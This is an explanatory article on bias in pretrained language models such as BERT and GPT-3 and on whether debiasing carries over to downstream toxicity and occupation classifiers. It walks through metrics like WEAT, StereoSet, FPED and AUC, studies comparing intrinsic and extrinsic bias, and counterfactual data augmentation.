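# Debiasing general-purpose language models and whether it carries over to downstream classifiers

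## What is a debiased language model, and why might it matter to a classifier built on it?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Training on large amounts of general text teaches it grammar and which words tend to go together, but also the stereotypes in that text, for instance that nurses are women or that Muslims are violent. Companies and researchers then build other tools on the model, such as filters for abusive comments or programs that sort job applicants by occupation. A debiased language model is one whose makers have changed its training text, its training procedure or its weights (the numbers that training sets) so that it shows fewer of these associations on some test. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the tools built on it then treat people more fairly.

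The choice of test matters a good deal, as OpenAI's GPT-3 shows. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violent words. For Christians the figure was about 15. OpenAI retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to cut undesirable output, producing InstructGPT. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the experiment on InstructGPT and found few violent continuations for the word "Muslim". When they replaced the religious labels with made-up names typical of each religion, violent continuations rose several-fold, with a significant bias against Muslims. So the retraining had mostly fixed the model's response to the word but not to the names. ChatGPT did much worse than InstructGPT even on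 the word "Muslim", though not as badly as GPT-3.

Those models are long out of date, and the asymmetries researchers now describe are often subtler. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) cites work from 2023 to 2025 in which models' answers about religion and morals over-represent culturally dominant groups, including Western secular ones.

### From general text to a classifier

The initial training on general text is called pre-training, and it needs no human labels. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing hidden word pieces, 15% of each passage, from the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that the passages came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). Generative models such as GPT-3 predict the next word instead. GPT-3's filtered training text exceeded 570 gigabytes, and Abid and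 colleagues consider it infeasible to curate that much text by hand for the associations a model might learn from it.

A language model represents words and texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Older systems stored one fixed vector per word, called a static vector, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. BERT and its successors compute a new, contextual vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the rest of the text. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that a single static vector could account on average for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, in every layer of the three models tested. This complicates debiasing, because a developer can look up and edit the static vector for "Muslim",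 but a contextual model has no such entry. It computes one vector for the word in "I am a Muslim" and another in a news report about a bombing.

To turn BERT into a toxicity classifier, a builder collects comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless and trains the network further on them. This step is fine-tuning. BERT places a special marker at the front of every text, and the vector *c* that the last layer computes at that marker (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT) stands for the text as a whole. On top of this the builder adds one small layer, with a row of 768 weights for each label. With two labels the output is

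p(toxic) = exp(w_toxic · c) / [exp(w_toxic · c) + exp(w_harmless · c)]

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The new layer therefore has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, against 110 million that come from pre-training. *BERT* puts the cost of fine-tuning at an hour or less on a single Google Cloud TPU, for any of the tasks in the paper. The recipe has lasted: *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes it in much the same terms.

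Nearly all of the classifier's weights come from pre-training, but fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million of them along with the new ones, so the vector *c* for any given sentence changes too. If a developer removes the traces of religion from the general model's version of *c*, fine-tuning on the labelled comments can put them back. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how often that happens.

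Builders can adapt a large generative model without fine-tuning by prompting it, which means writing an instruction such as "Is the following comment toxic? Answer yes or no." Prompting leaves the weights as the developer released them. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias after Prompting* that it is sometimes the only way to adapt a model, since fine-tuning requires computing power, labelled data, expertise and access to weights that many developers do not release.

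### Bias in the model and bias in its use

"Bias" has two meanings here that are often confused. Intrinsic bias is a property of the general model, and researchers can measure it before giving the model a task. For example, they can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "he is a surgeon" than to "she is a surgeon", after allowing for how common each pronoun is. Extrinsic bias is a difference in how a working system treats social groups when it performs a task.

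Researchers link intrinsic and extrinsic bias to different harms. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) associates intrinsic bias with stereotyping and denigration. Extrinsic bias affects decisions. If a classifier recognises surgeons less reliably from biographies that use "she", an employer who relies on it may call fewer of those candidates back. The difference between groups in how often the classifier finds the correct label is called the true positive rate gap. In comment moderation, the usual worry is the false positive rate gap, the difference between groups in how often the classifier flags harmless text. A site that acts on those flags wrongly removes posts, disproportionately from people who mention being gay, Jewish or Muslim. If the classifier misses real abuse, the people targeted remain exposed to it.

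Researchers disagree on whether intrinsic bias does harm by itself. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, treat it as latent, causing harm only once someone adapts the model and applies it. Steed and colleagues regard a pre-trained model's stereotypes as harmful even before any application. The first view seems more natural for an encoder model like BERT, which turns text into vectors that no user ever sees. It fits a chatbot less well, because the general model's own sentences reach the public.

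### "I am a Muslim"

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) gives "I am a Muslim" as an example of innocuous text that a classifier may label as hate speech. Suppose someone posts this sentence on a news site that sends comments to a toxicity classifier. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and the site hides the comment because the score is above a threshold the site has chosen.

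Commercial moderation services were still making this kind of mistake in 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them that year with about five million queries and found that all five relied on identity terms (words that name a social group) when they flagged harmless text. On one test set, "muslim" was among the five words that contributed most to false alarms by OpenAI's moderation service. Amazon's service ran on multilingual versions of BERT; the makers of the other four did not disclose what type of model they used.

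The wrongful flag could have originated in the pre-training text. If web pages mention Muslims mostly in connection with violence, the general model's vector for "I am a Muslim" may already resemble its vectors for violent or hostile text before anyone builds a classifier on it. Steed and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the word "gay" in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They reason that its frequent use as an insult on the web could be enough to make a fine-tuned classifier flag it, even if it never appears in the labelled comments.

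A classifier's bias may also come from the labelled comments it is trained on. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 127,820 training comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "muslim" appeared in 0.20% of the toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments, and "gay" appeared in 3% and 0.5%. In a separate test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same rate held in the training data, about 130 training comments contained "muslim" and roughly 25 of those were toxic. Comments containing the word were therefore harmless about four times in five, but still twice as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The classifier was a convolutional network with no language model like BERT underneath, and early versions trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Skewed task data can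 evidently cause the problem even without a biased language model.

The skew need not reflect how people write, either. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists other possible causes: who uses the site, the labellers' prejudices, and how the researchers picked comments to label.

Finally, the flag can come from how the classifier is trained. Training rewards the network for getting the labels right overall, and 130 comments out of 127,820 hardly affect the total. Dixon and colleagues argue that with so few examples, the error signal doesn't force the network to distinguish an insult about Muslims from a plain mention of them, so it overgeneralises from the word. Length adds to the problem, because toxic comments in their data tended to be short, and "I am a Muslim" is four words long, with no other words to lower the score. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that another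 engineering choice, compressing a large model to make it cheaper to run, can amplify its biases.

Who gets hurt depends on how the site uses the score. For this reason, Dixon and colleagues distinguish a model's bias from the unfairness of its use. If a site deletes everything above the threshold, people who write about being gay or Muslim lose their posts. If moderators use the same scores to decide which comments to review first, those people may see their comments published sooner than everyone else's.

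### The bias transfer hypothesis

Debiasing a general model directly changes only what the model learned in pre-training, so its value to a classifier depends on how much of the classifier's behaviour comes from pre-training. Steed and colleagues named the relevant claim the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, stereotypes in the pre-trained model persist through fine-tuning and cause harm on the classifier's task, so changing the model's bias ought to change the classifier's. The weaker form allows for other causes and holds only that the pre-trained model determines most of the downstream harm ("downstream" means after adaptation to a task, and "upstream" means before it). Even this is a demanding claim, because it gives pre-training more influence than the labelled data. It is much more likely that pre-training contributes something, but that would not justify relying on upstream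 debiasing alone.

A correlation between bias in a general model and bias in a classifier built on it does not show that the first causes the second. Suppose the identity terms with the most negative associations in the general model are also the ones the classifier flags most. The classifier may have inherited these associations from the model, but it could also have learned them from its labelled comments alone, because those comments come from the same culture as the general model's training text. People use "gay" as an insult in both web pages and comment sections. To separate these explanations, someone has to change the bias in the general model and test whether the classifier's bias changes too. Sivakumar and colleagues, who extend the transfer hypothesis to prompted models, say explicitly that they measure correlation and make no causal claim.

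The hypothesis is attractive because it would make bias less work to fix. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all leading language systems derived from a handful of pre-trained models, so they could all inherit the same flaw and benefit from the same improvement. In slides for a conference talk, Steed and colleagues said that if the hypothesis were true, repairing a pre-trained model once could prevent harm in many classifiers.

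The alternative is to debias each classifier separately. According to Jin and colleagues, this can require extra training objectives, a definition of fairness suited to the task, labels for the relevant attribute (such as which comments are in African American English), and sometimes demographic data about users. A small company that wants to filter comments may have none of these, and it may have good reasons not to ask users for information such as their religion. If upstream debiasing worked, the company could download the debiased model, fine-tune it as usual, and get a fairer classifier without demographic labels.

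Who should do the work of reducing a classifier's bias depends largely on where that bias comes from. If it transfers from the general model, and removing it there also removes it from the classifier, the responsibility falls mainly on the general model's developer, who has the access and computing power to fix it and whose fix would reach everyone building on the model. If the labelled data matter more, the classifier's builder has to collect better comments, check how people labelled them and measure error rates for each group, and calling the underlying model "debiased" offers little reassurance. The developer would still have to answer for stereotypes in text that the model itself produces. Even a conscientious developer cannot verify the benefit alone, because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, whether a change to the general model has reduced harm is visible only in the applications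 built on it.

Prompting shifts more of the responsibility for fixing bias back to the model's developer. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, a free and widely used toxicity classifier from a unit of Google, and attributes the closure to the evolution of AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. A site that replaces Perspective by prompting a general model has no labelled comments to improve and usually can't adjust the weights. It can reword the prompt, change the threshold or choose another model, but any bias in the weights is left for the developer to fix.

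## How is bias measured in the general model and in the classifier?

Developers who call a model debiased usually rely on a better score on one of a handful of tests. Intrinsic tests compare either the general model's vectors for certain words or the probabilities it gives to words and sentences, while extrinsic tests count a classifier's mistakes. Someone choosing a model to build on often has only intrinsic scores, so it matters whether they predict extrinsic ones.

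### Distances between vectors

The standard intrinsic measure for static vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They modelled it on a psychology experiment that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. The researcher picks four lists of words. The target lists, X and Y, might hold stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, and the attribute lists, A and B, might be "he, him" and "she, her". The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each target word w then gets an association score:

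s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If s is positive for "physician", the word's vector lies closer to the male words than to the female ones. Researchers usually report the effect size, which compares the two lists of jobs:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two male jobs have association scores of 0.2 and 0.1, and two female jobs have scores of −0.1 and −0.2. The means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so d is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. Because d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, it would still be 1.9 if debiasing shrank all four scores to a tenth of their size.

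WEAT needs a single vector for each word, which a contextual model doesn't have. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), by May and colleagues (2019), instead puts each word into a bland sentence such as "This is the ..." and applies the same formula to the vectors for the whole sentences. With BERT, the sentence vector is the one at the marker in front of the text.

SEAT works only if its bland template sentences add nothing of their own. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this for gender and occupation by scoring 20 random subsets of ten professions with several supposedly neutral templates. If the templates were neutral, a subset that scored high with one should have scored high with the others. Many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which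 contain the same words, produced scores with a slightly negative correlation. Results were more consistent when the researchers used the vector of the inserted word instead of the whole sentence.

### Probabilities of words and sentences

BERT learned by filling in blanks, so a researcher can also give it "___ is a doctor" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". In an example from Delobelle and colleagues, BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.615. That number is hard to interpret alone, because "he" is commoner than "she" in most text and may come out ahead whatever the job. Kurita and colleagues (2019) correct for this by blanking out the job as well and dividing by the probability the pronoun has then. Their log probability bias score is

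log [P(he | ___ is a doctor) / P(he | ___ is a ___)] − log [P(she | ___ is a doctor) / P(she | ___ is a ___)]

Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.2 in the doctor sentence, and that with both words blank "he" has 0.5 and "she" 0.1. Adding "doctor" then multiplies the probability of "he" by 1.23 and doubles that of "she", so the score is 0.21 − 0.69 = −0.48. "He" is still about three times as likely as "she" in the doctor sentence, but the negative score indicates an association between doctors and women. Whether the higher probability of "he" or the negative score counts as bias depends on what the model is for.

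CrowS-Pairs, a dataset by Nangia and colleagues (2020), uses pairs of whole sentences, for instance "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". BERT doesn't directly give the probability of a sentence. The test therefore hides one word at a time, records the log probability of the correct word given all the others, and adds these up over the set U of words that both sentences share:

score(S) = sum over u in U of log P(u | all other words of S)

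Here U is "can't drive". The comparison leaves out "women" and "men" so that the general frequency of those words doesn't decide the result. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%.

StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), typically keeps the group fixed and changes what the sentence attributes to it. One item pairs "The Iranian man might be a terrorist individual" with the same sentence containing "hardworking". A third version puts an unrelated word in the gap. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items in which the model finds the stereotyped version more probable than the anti-stereotyped one. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which it finds a meaningful version more probable than the meaningless one. StereoSet combines the two into the idealised context association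 test score, or ICAT:

ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

If a model prefers the stereotype in 12 of 20 items about one group, its stereotype score (ss) is 60. Each item also allows two comparisons between a meaningful version and the meaningless one. If the model prefers the meaningful version in 36 of these 40 comparisons, its language modeling score (lms) is 90. ICAT is then 90 × 40 / 50 = 72, where the 40 is the smaller of ss and 100 − ss. A perfect model has an ICAT of 100, a completely stereotyped one 0, and one that chooses at random 50.

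Suppose debiasing brings ss down to 55 but also lowers lms to 80. ICAT is 80 × 45 / 50 = 72 again, because the loss in language modelling cancels out the gain in fairness. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Meade and colleagues, in which better scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs could accompany changes in language-modelling ability. A stereotype score is therefore of little use without the language modelling score.

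Both benchmarks also ignore how strong each preference is, so a near tie counts as much as an overwhelming preference. And a model can score 50% overall while stereotyping some groups heavily and showing the opposite preference for the rest.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Extrinsic measures start from a table of the classifier's right and wrong decisions for each group. In this invented example, a toxicity classifier is tested on 100 comments that mention Muslims and 100 that mention Christians.

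| Comments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims, toxic | 16 | 4 |
| Mention Muslims, harmless | 24 | 56 |
| Mention Christians, toxic | 14 | 6 |
| Mention Christians, harmless | 8 | 72 |

The classifier flags 16 of the 20 toxic comments about Muslims (a true positive rate of 80%) and 14 of the 20 about Christians (70%), a gap of 10 points. It also flags 24 of the 80 harmless comments about Muslims (a false positive rate of 30%) and 8 of the 80 about Christians (10%), a gap of 20 points. So it catches slightly more of the abuse aimed at Muslims, but it wrongly flags harmless comments about them three times as often as harmless comments about Christians. Researchers also compare precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, which here is 40% for Muslims and 64% for Christians.

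A system satisfies equality of opportunity if its true positive rate is the same for every group. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well. For occupation classifiers, researchers usually compute the gap in true positive rates on BiasInBios, De-Arteaga and colleagues' (2019) dataset of biographies.

With dozens of identity terms there are too many pairs to compare one by one. Dixon and colleagues therefore sum each term's distance from the overall rate, and call the result the false positive equality difference:

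FPED = sum over all identity terms i of |FPR − FPR_i|

In the example, the overall false positive rate is 32/160 = 20%, so FPED = |0.20 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.20. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for missed toxic comments. Here the overall rate is 25% and the groups' rates are 20% and 30%, so FNED is 0.10. Because both measures are sums, a longer list of terms tends to produce a larger number, and scores from different lists can't be compared.

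A classifier that flags every comment has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100% for both groups, so every gap and equality difference is zero. The gaps are also zero for a classifier that flags nothing and, apart from chance variation, for one that flags half of all comments at random. A debiasing method can therefore shrink a gap just by making the classifier worse, so a gap means little unless the error rates are reported with it.

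### Thresholds and swapped identities

All of these rates change with the threshold a site chooses. Borkan and colleagues, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, avoid choosing a threshold by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

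Each identity has three AUC scores. The subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the identity. The second score compares harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't, and a low value suggests false positives. The third compares toxic comments that mention it with harmless comments that don't, and a low value suggests missed toxic comments.

The second version can detect a problem that the subgroup AUC misses. Suppose a classifier gives harmless comments about Muslims a score of 0.5 and toxic ones 0.9, while other harmless comments get 0.1 and other toxic ones 0.4. The ranking within each set is perfect, so both AUCs are 1 and there is no gap between the groups. But every harmless comment about Muslims scores higher than every toxic comment about anything else, so the second AUC is 0. No single threshold works for both sets, because at 0.3 the site hides all the harmless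 comments about Muslims, and at 0.6 it lets through all the toxic comments about anything else. A classifier that scores at random would also show no gap between groups, but its AUC would be about 0.5 instead of 1.

Counterfactual tests compare texts that are identical except for the identity term. This solves a problem with ordinary error gaps, which is that comments about different groups also differ in other ways. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a hate speech test suite, each of which exists in a version for seven groups. For a group g they define the excess error as

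Δ_g = mean over all templates t of (e_tg − average of e_th over the other six groups h)

where e_tg is 1 if the classifier gets group g's version of the template wrong and 0 if it gets it right. They tested four current large models by prompting, and all had balanced accuracies (the average of the rates for hateful and harmless text) between 0.953 and 0.966. Two of them nevertheless missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The apparent differences in false positives mostly disappeared once the templates were the same. They came from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes for only some groups. An ordinary false positive gap on the full suite would have blamed the classifier for the make-up of the test.

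### Do the two kinds of measure agree?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found that 34 papers at the main language processing and fairness conferences in 2020 used WEAT or SEAT. They knew of no research confirming that a better score meant a fairer application, so they tested this themselves with static vectors.

The researchers trained word vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used two methods to decrease or increase the bias. One method removed stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text, and the other moved chosen word vectors closer together or further apart. They used each set of vectors in a new system for one of two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, has sentences such as "The physician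 hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the bias score is how much better the system does when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The second task was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where the bias score was the difference in precision or recall (the true positive rate) between target groups.

Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between WEAT and the bias of the finished system that held in all conditions. For English coreference, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. For recall, this was because a moderate positive correlation when they had moved the vectors cancelled out a moderate negative one when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation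 for gender and only one for migrants, in a narrow condition, which they attributed to noise.

The vectors were frozen while the task systems were trained, so the correlation can't be missing because fine-tuning overwrote the associations that WEAT measured.

The best-known comparison for contextual models is by Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They measured how unevenly 19 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, treated different genders, races and religions. The intrinsic measures included CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual embeddings, and a score based on templates such as "___ is a doctor". The extrinsic measures included false positive rates in toxicity detection and the toxicity of text the models generated.

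Bias in toxicity detection on Jigsaw's data had a correlation with CEAT of −0.12 for gender, −0.06 for race and 0.28 for religion. It correlated no better with the template score, at 0.26, −0.37 and −0.37 respectively. A few other pairs of measures did correlate, most strongly for race on a different hate speech dataset (0.73). StereoSet scores did not correlate significantly with stereotypes in generated text.

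With 19 models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual test, which could easily miss a modest real relationship. The models also differ in size, design and training text, any of which might affect one measure and not the other. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, add that none of the 19 had been debiased. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can't pick the fairest of several off-the-shelf models by intrinsic score, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer reduces the bias of one model.

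Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five variants of BERT or RoBERTa to predict occupations from BiasInBios. The gap between women and men correlated strongly with one contextual version of WEAT and less with CrowS-Pairs. With only five models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant, so their more useful finding is that the intrinsic measures are inconsistent with each other. They advise against relying on vector-based tests and recommend measuring fairness on the actual task.

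### No link, or bad measurements?

The correlations may be weak because stereotyped associations and unfair treatment have little to do with each other, or because the two are linked but the measures are too poor or too badly matched to show it.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, defend the first view with a thought experiment in which four groups, from the north, east, south and west, write reviews. Southerners use "northern" as a term of complaint, and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier trained on the reviews learns that "northern" is negative, which is a biased association. If a developer removes this association, the classifier starts to misread southerners' complaints, and northerners gain nothing. Debiasing a group's name helps its members only if they use the name more than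 others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call the idea that they do the in-group affinity assumption, and find little support for it in the social sciences. They also found no correlation between the two kinds of measure in widely used language models.

The argument is sound, but it concerns how well a system works for the people who *write* the text, which they say differs from extrinsic bias as most of the field measures it. The false positive rate gap is about text that *mentions* a group. The writer of "I am a Muslim" is normally a Muslim, so the assumption looks reasonable for sentences like this. The thought experiment shows that a link isn't guaranteed, but there may still be one for identity terms in toxicity detection.

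Katô and Miyao argue that the two bias measures were mismatched. They noticed that one of the WEAT word lists in the 2020 study tests whether men are associated with mathematics and women with the arts, whereas WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors for each comparison, but took the WEAT words from the task's own data. For coreference, the correlations rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. Because the researchers had altered the bias deliberately, this suggests that changing these associations changed the system's behaviour.

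The same repair did almost nothing for hate speech detection, where correlations with WEAT stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech. Coreference, such as deciding whether "he" is the physician, depends quite directly on how close two words are, while judging a tweet depends on how all its words combine. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero didn't guarantee an unbiased system, since vectors with that score still left a difference of about 0.1 in the system's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall).

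Cao and colleagues tried similar fixes to bias measures for contextual models. When they replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Its correlation for toxicity detection rose only to 0.04 for gender, 0.08 for race and 0.42 for religion. Restricting StereoSet to the racial groups that both measures covered moved its correlation with stereotypes in generated text from −0.18 to 0.08, still indistinguishable from zero.

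Mismatch explains a good part of the missing correlation for coreference and, on present evidence, much less of it for toxicity classifiers. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes an intrinsic measure that correlated strongly with extrinsic ones when researchers computed both on the same dataset. It repeated the comparison with the intrinsic measure computed on WinoBias, and the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). An intrinsic test that is closer to the task may predict the result better, but it measures less of the general model apart from any task. A developer who releases a model for thousands of unknown uses can't choose the word list to suit each one. Where the general model can already perform the task, researchers can apply the same metric before and after adaptation, as Sivakumar and colleagues do for prompting.

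### Noisy benchmarks

Even a well-matched measure is useless if it is mostly noise. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, and the coreference sets WinoBias and Winogender) and found unstated assumptions, ambiguities, inconsistencies, and often no clear account of what the benchmark was supposed to measure. In the StereoSet item about the Iranian man, for example, "hardworking" isn't the opposite of "terrorist", and the two words differ in how common they are and in which sentences they fit, so a preference for one may have little to do with Iranians. Delobelle and colleagues think defects like these may explain why CrowS-Pairs tracked the occupation gap poorly.

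Extrinsic measures are also noisy. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts 100 times each and changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The share of completions that a classifier labelled negative went from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Templates are another weak point of both kinds of measure. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies by hand, keeping the meaning roughly the same, and tested RoBERTa on both versions. With the template "[person] is [trait]", 22% of positive traits were more strongly associated with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, while "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that RoBERTa is biased towards men or strongly biased towards women.

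The toxicity results were less dramatic. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments, had an FPED of 7.69 and an FNED of 1.22 when tested with five of Dixon and colleagues' templates (the values exceed 1 because they are sums over many identity terms). With 43 rewordings, the averages were 5.78 and 2.77. False positives remained the larger problem, but FNED had more than doubled. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the model had a significant gender bias or which direction it went. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which covers fewer tasks but more models, reports findings consistent with these.

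Templates are partly defensible. If a model treats men and women differently in the present tense but not in the past, that difference is a real property of the model, and the mistake is generalising from one sentence. The remedy would be to use many more templates and report the spread, and Seshadri and colleagues recommend something close to this, along with handcrafted datasets where suitable ones exist. Wang and Song's 421 templates protect against the problem much better than five did. But many published debiasing results rely on small sets of templates, and a modest improvement on one of those could disappear if the wording changed.

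A precise measure can still mislead a developer who optimises for it. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that large models had written for different audiences, with 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 pairs for different age groups. A formula gave each message a persuasion score by adding up its language of agency, its certainty and, with a small weight, its commands. Islam then used simple word edits to bring the two scores in each pair closer together, which reduced the average gap between messages for men and for women from 0.727 to 0.309. But two other language models that were not involved in the editing rated the framing of the paired messages as *more* different than before, by 0.053 and 0.063 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The same happened for age, and with two other rewriting methods.

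The increases are small, and the raters were language models whose ratings agreed only weakly with those of a single human annotator in a trial. The study also compares two measures of finished text, so it doesn't directly test whether intrinsic scores predict a classifier's behaviour. Still, the result went in the same direction for both raters and all three ways of rewriting. The messages for women also used warmer words, but the formula for the persuasion score had no term for warmth.

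## How do methods that retrain the model reduce its bias?

A general model associates doctors with men partly because its training text does. Some methods train the model further, or retrain it from scratch, on text that includes both a "he" and a "she" version of each sentence about doctors. Others change the training objective.

### Swapping words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation produces the balanced text automatically. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, defined it for labelled data. If D is a set of texts x with labels y, and c is a function that swaps words, the augmented dataset is

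D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

Each swapped copy keeps the original's label, so the swapped word doesn't help a system predict the label. For a language model, the words it has to predict serve as the labels.

The program needs a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. It replaces each listed word in the training sentences with its partner. Two-sided augmentation trains the model on both the original sentences and the altered copies, while one-sided augmentation uses only the altered copies.

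Swapping gendered words works well in "The doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", because the version with "she" is just as plausible, but it turns "Queen Elizabeth greeted her guests" into "King Elizabeth greeted his guests". Swapping religious terms can also make true statements false. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" is harmless in "I am a Muslim", but "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes a false statement about Christians. Because the method swaps words from a list without distinguishing prejudices from facts, it weakens both.

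The program that swaps gendered words also has to distinguish between two uses of "her", because "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech tags for this. They also left gendered words unchanged when the words referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this exception can backfire. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy is identical to the original, so the stereotype appears twice in the training data.

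Their solution was to swap names too. They paired the 2,500 most common American names of each gender, matching them by frequency and by how exclusively one gender uses them. (Pairing John with Taylor, which both genders use, would turn some male Taylors into Johns, leaving their gender unchanged.) They also suggested swapping each document with a probability of one half instead of duplicating it, because duplicated text has unnatural statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times. In static vectors, substitution with name swapping gave an average WEAT effect size of 0.95, against 1.39 for the best variant without it.

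Augmentation is harder in languages like French, because changing a person's gender also means changing the surrounding articles and adjectives. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a version that reinflects the whole sentence.

Lu and colleagues swapped words in the labelled data for a specific task, as builders can also do with toxic comments. In one coreference system, this cut the average difference between the scores for "he" and "she" across occupations by 66% without reducing accuracy. This result doesn't show what happens when a developer swaps words in the general model's training text and someone else supplies the labelled data.

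### Augmentation and dropout in BERT

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues at Google (2020) made copies of English Wikipedia text with the gendered words swapped. They then trained the larger version of BERT from scratch for a million steps on both the original text and the swapped copies. They also tried a one-sided version that needs less computation, in which they continued training the public model on the swapped copies alone. This changed the bias scores more but sometimes overshot, leaving professions associated with the opposite gender.

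Their other method, which needs no word list, is to increase dropout. Dropout is a standard way to prevent overfitting. It removes a random share of the network's internal values at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to depend too heavily on any of them. BERT's attention mechanism, through which the vector for one word draws on the other words in the sentence, reinforces associations between words that occur together. Webster and colleagues hypothesised that interrupting this mechanism more often would weaken gender associations. They raised BERT's dropout rates from 10% to 15% for attention and to 20% for the other internal values, then trained the public model for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text.

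A test called DisCo measured bias before fine-tuning. The model completes templates such as "Maria studied ___ at college". The score is the average number of completions per template that the model offers significantly more often for one gender. One version of the test uses names, and the other uses gendered nouns such as "the poetess".

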